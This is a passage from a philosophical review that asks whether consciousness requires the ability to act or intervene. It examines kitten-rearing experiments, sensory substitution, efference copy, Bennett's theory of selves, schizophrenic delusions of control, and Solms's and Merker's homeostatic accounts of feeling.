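In 1963 Richard Held and Alan Hein published the experiment that people most often cite in favour of the theory. They raised ten pairs of kittens, mostly in darkness, and put each pair in a lit drum with striped walls for three hours a day. One kitten walked in a harness. Bars and chains carried the other kitten in a small basket along a matching path. Both kittens saw much the same things, but only the walking kitten could change what it saw by walking.

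After an average of about 33 hours in the drum, the walking kittens stretched out their paws when Held and Hein lowered them towards a surface, but the carried kittens did not. Held and Hein also used a "visual cliff", a sheet of glass with a surface just beneath one side and a drop beneath the other. The walking kittens stepped down on the shallow side in all 12 trials, whereas the carried kittens chose that side only about half the time. But the carried kittens did follow moving objects with their eyes, and they passed both tests after two days of free movement in the light.

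The experiment measured behaviour, not experience. Prinz suggests that the two kittens in a pair may have had identical visual experiences, and that the carried kitten hadn't learned to use them to guide its paws. He points out that nobody had replicated the study, and that young children with muscle atrophy, who have moved very little, understand the space they see as well as other children do. There may also have been too little in the drum to interest the carried kitten. Richard Walk and colleagues reported in 1988 that dark-reared kittens that couldn't walk about, but had toy cars to watch, later avoided the deep side of the cliff too.

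The carried kittens could also move their eyes and had walked about in the dark, so they were not completely inactive. Hein later found that kittens can't learn to reach for things by sight until they can guide their walking by sight, and he investigated whether eye movements come before both. The 1963 experiment therefore gives some support to the history version, if we read that version as a causal claim about learning to guide movement by sight. The experiment doesn't show that a kitten that had never acted would have no experiences.

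### Seeing through the skin and sensing north

In 1969 Paul Bach-y-Rita and colleagues described a device that converts the picture from a television camera into touch. A 20 × 20 grid of vibrators in the back of a dentist's chair reproduced the picture on the sitter's skin. With practice, blind users could recognise familiar objects and tell when one object partly hid another. Users who steered the camera came to sense the objects as being out in front of them, while those who didn't went on feeling patterns on their backs. Once, when somebody moved the zoom lever and the picture suddenly grew, the user threw up his arms and leaned backwards, although the vibrators were behind him.

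This evidence has more to do with action than the kittens' behaviour does, because it concerns how objects seemed to the users and compares people who controlled the camera with people who didn't. But it comes from the reports of a small number of users. Steering the camera also gives the user information, because she can tell which changes in the picture come from her own movements. Someone who knew how the camera was turning without controlling it might also learn to sense objects at a distance.

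Prinz doubts that the users' experience became visual. People can feel the texture of a pavement through a cane, and they can learn of smoke from an alarm without smelling it. He thinks that users learn to automatically infer the positions of objects from touch. Whether or not he is right, the users felt the vibrations from their first minute in the chair, so they had experiences before they learned to steer. Learning to steer may have changed what those experiences were of. The device therefore supports the history version only for the perception of objects at a distance.

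More recent studies give people a sense they don't normally have. A belt with a compass and a ring of vibrators buzzes on whichever side of the waist faces north, so the buzzing moves around the waist as the wearer turns. Saskia Nagel, Peter König and colleagues (2005) had four people wear such a belt for six weeks, and two of them reported a marked change in how they experienced space. In a later study by Sabine König and colleagues (2016), nine people wore a belt for seven weeks. They reported changes in how they perceived both space and the belt's signal, and they trusted their sense of direction more. Brain scans showed activity in areas that deal with movement and navigation. Sabine König and colleagues concluded only that their results were compatible with the sensorimotor theory.

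In 2023 Vincent Schmidt and colleagues reported a larger study, in which 27 people trained with the belt for six weeks and then explored a virtual town. Afterwards they pointed towards places in the town more accurately than 26 people who had had neither the belt nor the training. This is good evidence that the belt helps people learn their way around. It is weaker evidence about experience, and the study doesn't separate the effect of acting from the effect of knowing where north is. Comparing belt wearers who walk with belt wearers who are pushed in a wheelchair would test the role of action more directly. Even a large difference would concern how people experience direction, not whether they are conscious, because all the wearers were conscious before they put on the belt.

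### Causes or parts?

Prinz accepts that action affects what people perceive, but argues that none of the evidence shows action to be *part* of perceiving. A lamp with a motion sensor shines only when something moves, but the movement is not part of the light. Similarly, watching a speaker's lips can change which syllable a listener hears, but nobody concludes from this that seeing is part of hearing.

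He applies the same reasoning to lenses that swap left and right. People who wear them reach the wrong way at first but correctly after some practice. Noë takes this to mean that the way things look changes with the wearer's readiness to move. Prinz thinks it more likely that vision stays reversed and the arm adapts, as it does when people learn to comb their hair in a mirror. He argues that even if vision did change, the new habits of movement might only have caused the change.

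Prinz also thinks the theory explains senses other than vision poorly. Two perfumes can smell different even if they are equally pleasant and people sniff them in the same way. If movement determines the character of experience, every difference in smell should come with a difference in movement, but he sees no sign that it does.

Block made a related objection in his 2005 review of Noë's book. He thinks the brain is the smallest system whose state is enough to determine what someone experiences. On that view, two people whose brains were in the same state would have the same experience, even if only one of them had a working body. The body would affect experience only through its effects on the brain. Aizawa (2019), in *Is perceiving bodily action?*, argues that research on eye movements doesn't support the claim that perceiving is bodily action, and that research on paralysis strongly challenges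 it. In *Visual experiences during paralysis* (2011), for example, four volunteers saw faces clearly while trying and failing to move their eyes.

Defenders of the sensorimotor theory can reply that it requires knowledge rather than motion. A paralysed person may still know how the plate's image would change if she stood up, just as a pianist with two broken wrists still knows how to play. This is a fair reply to anyone who takes the theory to mean that people see only while they move. But defenders who make it give up the present-action version. They also give up the capacity version unless knowing how to do something entails being able to do it, and the pianist example suggests that it doesn't.

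That leaves the history version, which holds only if the knowledge has to come from acting. Evolution might supply some of it, and Prinz's stationary observer might acquire the rest by watching things turn. The reply also doesn't establish premise 4, because knowledge, like movement, can be a cause of experience. A convincing test would have to show that removing a person's sensorimotor knowledge, while leaving the rest of the visual system as it was, changed the experience at once. Nobody knows how to remove only that knowledge, and it may be impossible if the knowledge is spread throughout the visual system.

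### Knowing what one could do

In *Knowing What We Can Do*, Ward, Roberts and Clark (2011) agree that perceptual experience consists in a kind of practical knowledge, but they think the sensorimotor theory picks the wrong kind. Noë holds that perceivers know how their movements would affect what they see, whereas Ward, Roberts and Clark hold that perceivers know how the things they see affect what they can do. They define an *action space* as the range of goals and projects that a person could currently pursue, whatever the exact movements involved. On their view, seeing a cup means grasping directly that one could pick it up, drink from it, or tell it apart from the cup beside it.

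Their main evidence against the sensorimotor theory comes from goggles that Ivo Kohler tested. The left half of each lens was blue and the right half yellow. After several weeks, colours looked normal to the wearers again:

| | Before | At first | After adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light reaching the eye as it turns | Normal | Shifts between blue and yellow | Still shifts between blue and yellow |
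| How a white wall looks | White | Half blue, half yellow | White |
| How the wearer sorts things by colour | Correctly | Wrongly | Correctly |

The sensorimotor theory explains experience by how "sensation" depends on movement. If "sensation" means stimulation of the eye, the goggles have permanently changed that dependence, yet the wearer's experience has returned to normal. If it means experience, the theory explains experience in terms of experience. Ward and colleagues point out that the wearer's ability to sort things by colour changes exactly when the experience does, and conclude that this ability is what matters for experience. Noë and Susan Hurley reply that adapted wearers respond to an underlying pattern that the goggles merely disguise. Ward and colleagues think that nobody has specified that pattern in terms of sensation and movement.

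The table also fits the simpler explanation that wearers sort the wall with white things again *because* it looks white again. The ability would then be an effect of the experience rather than what the experience consists of. Prinz's distinction between causes and parts is therefore a problem for the action-space view too.

A different kind of support comes from DF, a patient who lost visual experience of shape and orientation through brain damage but still sees colour and texture. She can fluently post a card through a slanted slot while insisting that she can't see which way it slants. Ward and colleagues suggest that if asked whether she could put one finger on each side of the slot, she would have to try it to find out. Most people would know without trying. She can use information about the slot's slant to move her hand but not to plan, and they think this is why she doesn't experience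 the slant.

A further question is why knowing what one can do should feel like anything. Clark answers by imagining a creature that can tell directly whether it is detecting an object by sight or by touch, but has no access to how either sense works. If asked about the difference, it could say only that seeing and touching *feel* different. David Chalmers objected that this explains why the creature would say such things, not why it would have experiences. Ward and colleagues reply that experience involves nothing beyond the creature's way of representing the world as a place to act in. Someone who thinks experience does involve something more will not find this persuasive, since the reply denies that there was anything more to explain.

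On the action-space view, a perceiver only has to *take* herself to be able to act. She does this without reflection, and may do it even while she believes she can't. Ward and colleagues came to think "knowledge" was slightly too strong a word for this, because people under an illusion can perceive opportunities that aren't there. In their words, "it is the knowing, not the acting" that explains experience. Someone who has lost all power to move could therefore meet their condition, so the view doesn't support the capacity version for bodily action.

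Ward and colleagues' account comes closer to the mental-action version. They count sorting, tracking and comparing things as actions, and a person can do all of these without moving. Their account does require a capacity to plan, although they don't think this takes language or concepts. Dummett's trees could therefore see, provided that they could take themselves to be able to compare one passing cloud with another and use this in some simple planning.

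## Must a subject tell what it does from what merely happens?

Dummett's trees stay where they are, so any change in their view comes from something outside them. An animal's view can also change because the animal moves. When a fly turns right, the image of its surroundings sweeps left across its eyes, and the same sweep would occur if the fly kept still and its surroundings turned left. The fly needs to react differently in the two cases. According to the own-action version of the intervention requirement, nothing can have experiences unless it can tell changes it causes from changes that merely happen.

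### How a fly allows for its own movement

In 1950 the biologists Erich von Holst and Horst Mittelstaedt described an experiment with a hoverfly standing inside a drum with striped walls. When they turned the drum, the fly turned the same way. This reflex helps a fly hold its course when a gust swings it round, because following the image brings it back. The fly could also turn of its own accord while the drum was still. The stripes then swept across its eyes just as if the drum were turning, so the reflex should have turned the fly back, but it didn't.

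Von Holst and Mittelstaedt found evidence that the fly's nervous system does not simply switch the reflex off while the fly is moving itself. They twisted the fly's head through 180° on its flexible neck and fixed it there, so that the left eye was on the right. If the reflex had been off, the fly should have moved around the stationary drum normally. Instead, it went round in tight circles as soon as it started to move.

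They concluded that the reflex stays on. The nervous system keeps a copy of each motor command and uses it to predict the reafference, the sensory change that the movement itself will produce. Subtracting the prediction leaves the change that comes from outside:

change from outside = total change − predicted change

Suppose we count movement to the right as positive. When a normal fly turns 30° to the right, the image shifts by −30°, as the command predicts. The remainder is zero, so the reflex does nothing. When the fly's head is upside down, the same turn shifts the image by +30°, but the prediction is still −30°. The remainder is +60°, as if the drum had turned 60° to the right, so the reflex turns the fly further right. This makes the error larger, and the fly keeps circling.

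If you press gently on the side of one eye through the lid, the scene appears to jump, but it appears still when your eye muscles turn the eye. The finger moves the eye without the brain's usual command to the muscles, so the brain doesn't predict the shift in the image.

The mechanism can be very simple. In 2006 James Poulet and Berthold Hedwig reported that a single kind of nerve cell damps a cricket's hearing in time with its own chirps. Similarly, a speakerphone prevents an echo by subtracting the signal it has just sent to its loudspeaker from what its microphone picks up.

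### Does reafference make a self?

Several authors have proposed that a self begins with the ability to tell what it does from what merely happens. In *Consciousness in Action* (1998), the philosopher Susan Hurley argued that having a perspective on the world is partly a matter of keeping track of how one's perceptions depend on what one does, a practical skill that needs no concept of oneself. The neuroscientist Bjorn Merker argued in 2005 that consciousness evolved to solve a problem for mobile animals, whose own movements change what they sense. We experience a stable world, but not the corrections that keep it stable while our eyes and heads turn. Merker proposed that this is because consciousness gives the brain a version of the world for making decisions, with the effects of the animal's own movement already removed.

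Gáspár Jékely, Peter Godfrey-Smith and Fred Keijzer (2021) proposed that in animals with the first nervous systems, much sensing responded to the effects of the animal's own movements, and that this helped the animal to sense and act as a single unit, which they call a body-self. On their account, circuits that carry a copy of the motor command evolved later.

None of these proposals establishes the own-action version by itself. Merker's proposal, like William James's argument, is only about what consciousness evolved for. A body-self is a way of organising an animal, and one can describe it fully without mentioning experience. Hurley comes closest, but the speakerphone also keeps track of its own effects in some minimal sense. A defender of the own-action version needs a theory of why such tracking should have anything to do with feeling.

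### Seeing a coat and putting one on

The fly has to sort its sensations. An animal that learns has to sort its evidence in the same way, and here the mistake is easy to put into numbers. Suppose that it rains on 30% of days, and that people wear raincoats on 90% of wet days and 10% of dry ones. Then:

P(rain | coat) = (0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.27 / 0.34 ≈ 0.79

P(rain | do(coat)) = 0.30

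In *Why is anything conscious?*, Bennett, Welsh and Ciaunica (2024) imagine Bob, who has only ever seen Alice wear a raincoat when it was raining. Bob wants rain, so he forces her into the coat at gunpoint. This won't bring rain because the coat, like the barometer's needle, is evidence of the weather but doesn't affect it.

Bob will also learn the wrong thing if he doesn't distinguish his own acts from the events he observes. Suppose he tosses a coin each morning and, if it lands heads, puts the coat on Alice whatever the weather. On the other days she chooses for herself, with the probabilities above. If Bob doesn't record who put the coat on, he will find that it rains on about 43% of the days when she wears it. That figure is far too low for the days when she chose the coat and too high for the days when he put it on her.

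He can correct the mistake without Pearl's do(x) by adding a variable for who put the coat on. The chance of rain is 79% when Alice chose to wear the coat, but 30% when Bob put it on her. Bennett and his co-authors build their theory on this substitution. But it works here only because Bob decided by tossing a coin. If he put the coat on Alice whenever he heard rain on the roof, he would be like the experimenter who sets the barometer's needle low whenever she sees the pressure falling. So telling one's own acts from other events helps in learning causes, but it isn't enough.

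In *Subjectivity, Bayesianism, and Causality*, Ortega (2014) treats the distinction between what a subject does and what merely happens as part of being a subject. Bayesian probability theory describes how someone should revise their beliefs when they observe something. Ortega argues that this covers only a passive subject, and that a subject who acts needs one rule for its observations and another for its own actions. If a woman in a windowless room picks up her raincoat on a whim, a stranger who sees her has reason to think it is raining. Her own action gives her no such reason, even though both of them have witnessed the same event.

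Ortega models such a subject's experience as a game between two players, I and World. I's moves are the subject's actions, and World's moves are her observations. World can see every move and can also make secret moves, which the player I knows about but can't see. Ortega compares this to dreams, in which other people surprise us although our own imagination writes their lines. The dreamer still divides events into things she does and things others do, but she is wrong about where they come from.

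He also connects interventions with the work of the psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan. In Lacan's theory, as Ortega reads it, agency appears as a break in a pattern, such as a sequence of numbers where the 7 looks deliberately left out. An intervention is such a break because it cuts the usual link between the weather and the coat, so it is a good sign that an agent is at work. But Ortega's subject is something that holds beliefs, and his model would apply equally well to a subject that felt nothing.

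### From tagging one's acts to having a self

Bennett, Welsh and Ciaunica make the stronger claim that a creature which can tag its own acts in the right way has experiences. Their theory starts with a body whose surroundings can be in many possible states. The body can register or bring about only a finite number of things, each of which is true in some states and false in others. These things make up the body's *vocabulary*. A *statement* is a set of items from the vocabulary that can all be true together. The *extension* of a statement x, written E(x), is the set of all statements that contain x. Adding items to a statement makes it more specific and can only shrink its extension.

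A *policy* is a statement that limits what the organism does. Let I be the situations an organism meets and O the responses that keep it alive. A policy π is correct when:

E(I) ∩ E(π) = O

In other words, the policy allows exactly the responses to those situations that keep the organism alive. Several policies usually fit an organism's history so far. According to the theory, the organism should learn the *weakest* policy, the one with the largest extension, because that one commits it to the least. The proof that this is best assumes that all tasks the organism might face are equally likely. In *No Selves, No Consciousness*, Bennett (2026) relaxed that assumption in computer simulations of small artificial worlds. The weakest policy was still the best choice about 92% of the time, compared with about 70% for the shortest one.

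Next comes the *causal identity*, a set of items that is present whenever a particular source intervenes and absent when the same events happen without it. Suppose, to make this concrete, that Bob's body registers the following:

| Event | What Bob's body registers |
|---|---|
| Bob puts the coat on Alice | Coat on Alice, motor command, pull in the arms |
| Bob kicks a ball | Ball rolling, motor command, pressure on the foot |
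| Alice puts the coat on | Coat on Alice |
| The wind moves the ball | Ball rolling |

The pull in Bob's arms would be enough to distinguish his putting the coat on Alice from her putting it on herself, but it is absent when he kicks the ball. The motor command is present in both his acts and in neither of the other events. Bob's *first-order self* is the weakest causal identity that separates all his own interventions from matching events he merely observes. In this small example, it is just the motor command.

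Bennett and colleagues give two conditions for an organism to form such a self. Its vocabulary must contain something that marks its own acts, and its survival must depend on telling those acts from events that merely happen. The same process can produce causal identities for other things. Bob may form one for Alice and another for the wind. He predicts what each will do by working out what its interventions have in common, so he may treat both as having purposes. This would help explain why people readily attribute intentions to storms and tools.

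Higher orders of self arise when organisms predict each other. Alice's *second-order self* is her prediction of how Bob predicts her. Bennett and colleagues follow the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that a speaker means what she intends her hearer to recognise that she means. They infer that only a creature with a second-order self can communicate this way, and that access consciousness therefore requires one. Alice's *third-order self* is her prediction of what Bob thinks she thinks he thinks of her. This is supposed to let her treat her present acts as evidence about her future ones, make commitments and tell a continuous story about herself.

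Bennett's proofs about these higher selves concern what an agent can achieve. In one, a speaker has to send a yes or no to a listener who may, unknown to the speaker, reverse every message. The speaker can succeed at most half the time without testing the listener first, but every time after sending one test signal and seeing the response. Bennett calls the information from this test a second-order self. By that standard, a modem that sends a test signal and adjusts to the reply seems to have one too. In another proof, two players can't trust each other unless one of them can give up the option of cheating. Bennett doesn't mention experience in either proof.

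Experience comes into the theory through *valence*, the attraction or repulsion that a state has for an organism, so it is one of several theories that start from bodily needs. Bennett and colleagues argue that organisms start with good and bad and construct objects as their causes, rather than first perceiving neutral objects and then finding them good or bad. On this view, even redness is a complicated mixture of attractions and repulsions.

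A theorem supports this order of construction. Let E(μ) be the set of all the futures in which the organism survives. The cost of a policy, in bits, is:

F(π) = log₂|E(μ)| − log₂|E(π) ∩ E(μ)|

Suppose 16 courses of action would keep an organism alive, but an assumption built into it rules out eight of them. The loss is log₂16 − log₂8 = 1 bit. Any built-in assumption that rules out a way of surviving causes a loss like this, so the best learner would start with nothing fixed except the difference between surviving and not surviving. The theorem is about how many options an organism keeps open, and does not imply that survival feels like anything.

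### Does the theory derive experience or assume it?

The argument from a first-order self to experience goes roughly as follows:

1. Natural selection makes some states attractive to an organism and others repulsive.
2. The organism constructs its picture of the world, and of itself, out of these attractions and repulsions.
3. A first-order self gives them a single owner, the organism whose acts and survival are at stake.
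4. So there is something it is like to be that organism.

The first three steps could be true of a creature that felt nothing. "Attractive" might mean only that the organism tends to move towards a state, as iron filings move towards a magnet. The formal definitions only divide an organism's possible responses into those that keep it alive and those that don't. The claim that this division has a felt *quality* is an interpretation. In one definition, an input "means something" to an organism when it belongs to a task for which the organism has a policy. Bennett and colleagues interpret this as the presence of affect that compels the organism to act, but the definition requires only the policy.

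Bennett's theorem about tagging doesn't close the gap either. He proves that if an organism can do better by treating its own acts differently from identical events it merely observes, then its internal state must record which is which. This is almost trivial, because nothing can respond to a difference that leaves no trace in it. The speakerphone records the difference too. Bennett concedes that his theorems "are not sufficient conditions for phenomenology". He also explains that by "no selves, no consciousness" he means no consciousness like ours, which is a weaker claim than the own-action version.

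The theory has a further problem with simple organisms. Bennett and colleagues write that information processing in living things has quality "embedded into its very core". They also think that a bacterium is attracted to glucose but has no first-order self, and that experience begins only with that self, at about the level of a housefly. If the bacterium feels valence, then experience doesn't require a first-order self and the own-action version is false. If it doesn't, then valence alone isn't experience, and the tag must add what was missing. But the speakerphone has a tag without valence, and no theorem shows that combining a tag with valence produces feeling.

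One possible answer is that a feeling needs someone to feel it, and the first-order self is that someone. Many people will find the first claim plausible, but the second assumes that telling one's own acts from other events is what makes something a subject, which is the claim in dispute. Bennett and colleagues also suggest that a first-order self may need a centralised brain with a lasting structure, in which case an ant colony wouldn't have such a self. They may well be right, but the definition of a causal identity doesn't mention brains, and a colony might satisfy it.

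An earlier, more cautious version of the theory did not explain why feelings exist. They could be added with a separate function that paired each pattern of sensorimotor activity with a feeling, and a zombie would be a creature without that function. The later version has no such function because it identifies feelings with patterns of valence, and Bennett and colleagues conclude that zombies are impossible. This follows if the identity is true. But a housefly and its zombie twin would have the same vocabulary, policies and tags, so the formalism alone can't rule out the twin. The theory is best read as proposing that feeling is a certain kind of self-centred valuing. People might accept this identity because it explains a great deal, as they accepted that heat is molecular motion, but nobody has derived it from the mathematics.

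### Acting without the idea of an intervention

An animal may mark its own acts as its own without understanding them as interventions. An intervention can come from anything, such as a lorry that jolts a barometer. Lansdell (2020), in *Towards Intervention-Centric Causal Reasoning in Learning Agents*, describes a broom falling against a light switch. A person who sees the light come on will realise that she could turn it on by pressing the switch herself, because her finger would do the same thing to the switch as the broom did.

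It is doubtful whether other animals can move from observing a cause to producing it themselves. In 1997 Michael Tomasello and Josep Call imagined an ape that sees the wind shake a branch until fruit falls from it. They thought most primatologists would be astounded if the ape then shook the branch without ever having seen anyone do so. Lansdell reports that Woodward thinks only humans have the full idea of an intervention. On Woodward's view, some animals understand causes only through their own actions, while others can also learn from the actions of other agents.

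Rats may be able to do something in between. *Disentangled Representations for Causal Cognition* (Torresan and Baltieri, 2024) describes an experiment in which rats learned that a light led to both a noise and food. The rats later found a lever that produced the noise. They searched for food when the noise came on by itself, as if the light must have been on, but searched less when they had produced the noise by pressing the lever. The noise is evidence of the light only if the rat didn't cause it, just as Alice's coat is evidence of rain only if Bob didn't put it on her.

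Torresan and Baltieri point out that the rats may distinguish noises they make from other noises without being able to use an intervention to get food. In 2009, Dominic Dwyer and colleagues also put forward the simpler explanation that a rat busy with a lever has less opportunity to look for food.

Experiments with tools are also hard to interpret. A few capuchin monkeys learned to push food out of a tube with a stick without letting it drop into a trap, but only after much trial and error, and their persistent mistakes suggest that they never understood why the method worked. Some chimpanzees chose the correct end of the tube almost immediately, but researchers disagree about whether this shows causal understanding. New Caledonian crows drop stones into a tube of water to bring floating meat within reach. However, according to Lansdell, crows don't seem to invent new interventions from things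 they have only watched.

If consciousness required the full idea of an intervention, a capuchin struggling with the tube, and perhaps a human baby, would feel nothing. That is a good reason to reject such a strong requirement. The own-action version is more believable if it requires only something like the fly's distinction, which newborn babies appear to make. Philippe Rochat and Susan Hespos reported in 1997 that babies less than a day old turned their mouths towards a touch on the cheek more often when someone else touched them than when their own hand did.

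The full idea also doesn't look sufficient for consciousness. Lansdell trained a small neural network on a simulated five-by-five room. The network received images of a white square bouncing around until it hit a button that opened a door. It then had to steer a different square to the same button and through the door, which it learned to do after about 200,000 trials. Lansdell regards this transfer from observing to acting as a key sign of reasoning with interventions, but it gives little reason to think the network felt anything.

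### When people disown their own acts

Some people with schizophrenia seem to badly misjudge what they do and what merely happens to them. In cases that C. S. Mellor published in 1970, a typist watched her fingers pick up a pen and said she had no control over them. Another woman said the thoughts of a television presenter, Eamonn Andrews, were coming into her mind. Psychiatrists call the first belief a *delusion of control* and the second *thought insertion*. Both women were plainly conscious, and both described their experiences in detail.

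The psychologist Chris Frith explained delusions of control as a failure of the mechanism that von Holst and Mittelstaedt found in the fly. If the brain doesn't predict the effects of a movement properly, the movement will seem to come from somewhere else. Some experimental evidence supports this. Most people feel a touch less intensely when they produce it themselves, which is why they can't tickle themselves. In a study that Sarah-Jayne Blakemore, Frith and colleagues published in 2000, patients who heard voices or felt that others controlled their actions rated touches about equally intense whether or not they produced them themselves. Patients without these symptoms rated their own touch as weaker, as healthy people did.

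In 2005 Sukhwinder Shergill and colleagues used a device to press on people's fingers and asked them to reproduce the force by pressing with another finger. Healthy people pressed too hard, because their own push felt weaker than it was. People with schizophrenia reproduced the force more accurately.

Frith's explanation is less convincing for thought insertion. It isn't clear that the brain issues a command to have a thought and then predicts what the thought will be like. A failed prediction also doesn't explain why the woman blamed a particular television presenter rather than just finding her thoughts strange.

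These cases don't refute the own-action version, which allows for mistakes. The typist made the distinction but mistook her own movement for something that merely happened, just as a dreamer does with the remarks of the people in her dream.

The typist must also have kept a more basic kind of tagging, since she still knew that the fingers were hers even though she denied controlling them. People with such delusions can generally walk across a room and reach for a cup, and they don't usually complain that the scene lurches when they move their eyes. Much of the machinery that compensates for their own movements must therefore be working. This is the best defence of the own-action version against the clinical evidence, and it has some independent support because anyone can observe these abilities in the patients.

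However, this defence makes experience depend on the low-level mechanism of prediction and subtraction, so one might expect experience to fade as that mechanism fails. The touch experiment suggests the opposite, since patients with weaker subtraction felt their own touch *more* intensely. The mechanism removes sensations that the brain can predict, so when it partly fails, more of those sensations remain. The failure changes what people feel and whom they hold responsible for it, but there is no sign that they feel less.

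Experience might still vanish if the tagging failed completely. Nobody has described a patient with such a complete failure, and one would be very difficult to interview, because following a conversation requires telling one's own voice from other people's.

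## Is feeling part of how living things regulate themselves?

A speakerphone can subtract its own sound, but it has nothing at stake in the conversation. Bennett and colleagues tried to supply that stake with valence. Other theories also start from the needs of a living body, and hold that consciousness is part of *homeostasis*, the process by which a body keeps variables such as temperature and blood sugar within survivable limits. If they are right, consciousness may require the power to intervene on the body rather than on the outside world.

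### A torpedo has no needs

In 1953 the philosopher Hans Jonas published a critique of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. He criticized the claim by Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow that a torpedo steering by the sound of a ship behaves purposefully. Their paper grew out of war work in which Wiener and Bigelow tried to build a device that predicted where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it, as Pickering recounts in *The Birth of Cybernetics*. Jonas objected that such machines serve a purpose without having one. If the torpedo misses, the crew that fired it has failed, but the miss isn't bad for the torpedo.

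Better sensors or a better motor wouldn't change this. Jonas thought that an animal has emotion as well as perception and movement, and that this emotion comes from need. An organism has to keep exchanging matter with its surroundings and ceases to exist if it stops for long, whereas a machine still exists when it is switched off. A plant takes what it needs from the soil around its roots, but an animal must often cross a distance to reach food. Jonas thought that desire keeps the animal going until it gets there.

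He makes a good case that the torpedo lacks needs, but showing that needs bring feelings is harder. A houseplant dies without water, but few people think it feels thirsty. The torpedo also holds its course over a long distance without desiring anything. A theory of feeling has to explain why only some needs are felt.

### Several needs and an unfamiliar room

The neuropsychologist Solms offers such an explanation in *The Hard Problem of Consciousness and the Free Energy Principle* (2019). On his account, feeling appears only when regulation becomes difficult in a particular way. He doesn't believe that thermostats are conscious, or even that all living things are, and he accepts that people regulate their blood pressure without feeling it.

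A body has many needs, each with its own settling point. When a fixed response is enough to meet a need, the body can correct the error automatically, much as central heating does. This is harder when needs compete. Solms (2021), in *Précis of The Hidden Spring*, gives the example of an animal whose fear is 5 out of 10 and whose sleepiness is 9 out of 10. Adding these for a total need of 14 out of 20 would be useless, because sleep would reduce the total but might get the animal killed. The animal can't sleep and run away at the same time, so it has to put one need first, and which one should come first depends on the situation. Solms concludes that the brain must treat needs as separate categories and rank them afresh as circumstances change.

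Solms thinks that the purpose of feeling is to guide an organism's choices when it has no ready-made response. Evolution can build in priorities and responses for situations that an animal's ancestors often met. Breathing, for example, is usually automatic. But someone trying to escape from a burning building, in a room filling with carbon dioxide, has to choose which way to go. The feeling of suffocation gets worse when they go the wrong way and eases when they go the right way, so it can guide them out. Once an organism has learned a reliable response to a problem, it can respond automatically and no longer needs the feeling.

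Solms therefore adds three things to a thermostat:

| | Thermostat | Organism that feels, according to Solms |
|---|---|---|
| Needs | None of its own; one variable to control | Several, in separate categories |
| Priorities | Fixed | Depend on the circumstances |
| Unfamiliar situations | Same response as always | A choice, guided by whether the most pressing need is getting better or worse |

He also states the addition mathematically, using the neuroscientist Karl Friston's *free energy principle*. According to this principle, anything that maintains itself must limit the mismatch between the sensory states it predicts and the ones it gets. In the simplest case, with a single prediction error e, the quantity to minimise is:

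F = ½(ωe² − ln ω)

Here ω is the error's *precision*, an estimate of how reliable it is. Solms thinks that ordinary homeostasis needs only to reduce e, by acting or by revising predictions. An organism that makes choices must also adjust ω:

dω/dt = ½(1/ω − e²)

If the error e stays the same size, the precision ω settles at 1/e². It settles at 4 for a signal whose errors are usually about 0.5, and at 0.25 for one whose errors are usually about 2. The push towards action is proportional to ωe, so if both signals suddenly show an error of 2, the first gives a push of 8 and the second a push of only 0.5. A thermostat gives all its readings the same weight. Solms identifies feeling with the adjustment of these precision weights.

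But many machines make adjustments like this. Navigation software can give less weight to satellite readings when the signal is poor, and nobody thinks it feels anything. Solms can reply that the software has no needs and isn't trying to survive. That is reasonable, but it means his explanation of feeling has to rest on needs, because the equation also describes systems that have none.

### Why would ranking needs feel like anything?

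Solms's main argument is that scientists have been trying to explain the wrong example. People can see and learn things without being aware of them, so a complete account of how vision works doesn't explain why seeing feels like something. Feelings are different, he argues, because nobody can have a feeling without feeling it. But this is true by definition, and it doesn't show that the mechanism that ranks needs is a feeling. By the same reasoning, one could call the mechanism of vision "visual experience" and conclude that nobody can have it without experiencing it.

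He also argues from the need for categories. Thirst and fear differ in kind, not just in amount, and he thinks this is one reason they feel different. But a system can store things as different in kind without feeling any difference between them, as a hospital database does with blood groups.

A third argument is that a self-maintaining system has a point of view. It can detect the outside world only through effects on its own boundary, and a threat to its survival is bad *for it*. Solms thinks this justifies calling the system a subject. But he accepts that many such subjects feel nothing, so being a subject in this sense can't be what makes an organism conscious.

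These arguments rest on his view that brain activity and feeling are two appearances of one underlying process, as lightning and thunder both come from an electrical discharge. On this view, asking how the brain *produces* feeling is a mistake. But most bodily processes seem to have only the physical appearance, so we still need evidence about which ones have both.

Solms looks for that evidence in the upper brainstem, which lies beneath the cerebral cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. Damage to as little as two cubic millimetres there can abolish consciousness. Electrical stimulation of the area has produced intense emotions, including sudden suicidal depression in a patient with no psychiatric illness. However, the damage would also abolish consciousness if the brainstem merely switched on a cortex that generated the feeling. To show that the brainstem itself generates feeling, one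 would have to find feeling without the cortex.

### Children born with almost no cortex

Merker (2007), in *Consciousness without a cerebral cortex*, argues that such cases exist. He thinks consciousness serves "integration for action". An animal has to decide what to go for and what to do about it, given its needs, and Merker holds that a system in the upper brainstem brings these decisions together. The cortex supplies much of the detail of human experience, but in his view experience doesn't depend on it.

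Some of his evidence comes from the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield and his colleague Herbert Jasper, who by 1954 had experience of 750 epilepsy operations. Penfield operated under local anaesthetic, so patients could talk while he removed large areas of cortex. This never interrupted a patient's consciousness. But these patients still had a good deal of cortex left, so a better test is hydranencephaly, a condition in which a child is born with most or all of the cerebral hemispheres missing.

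Merker joined an internet group for families of children with the condition and read more than 26,000 of their messages. In October 2004 he spent a week with five of the families, whose children were between ten months and five years old, and recorded four hours of video. The children smiled and laughed, and they cried and arched their backs when unhappy. They responded differently to familiar people and had favourite toys and tunes. Despite severe motor disabilities, some kicked hanging trinkets to make a noise or used switches to turn on toys, presumably because they had learned what would happen. The children also had absence seizures, in which they briefly stopped responding, and their parents could easily tell when a child was "back". Alan Shewmon and colleagues had assessed four children with the condition in 1999 and judged all four conscious.

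Critics dispute both the anatomy and the interpretation. *An evidence-based critical review of the mind-brain identity theory* points out that scans of such children show a remnant of the frontal lobe, which might be producing their awareness. The scans don't show whether the remnant works, but its presence means the children don't provide a clean test. Ward (2007) objects that evidence from other people strongly suggests activity linking the cortex with the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain, is essential for consciousness. He also finds Merker's behavioural signs of consciousness rather vague. *Neural Design Principles for Subjective Experience* defends the majority view that human experience needs the cortex.

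Morin (2007) argues in *Consciousness is more than wakefulness* that the children's behaviour doesn't seem to require reflective consciousness. That may be so, but a child can enjoy a tune without reflecting on the enjoyment, and Merker claims no more than that.

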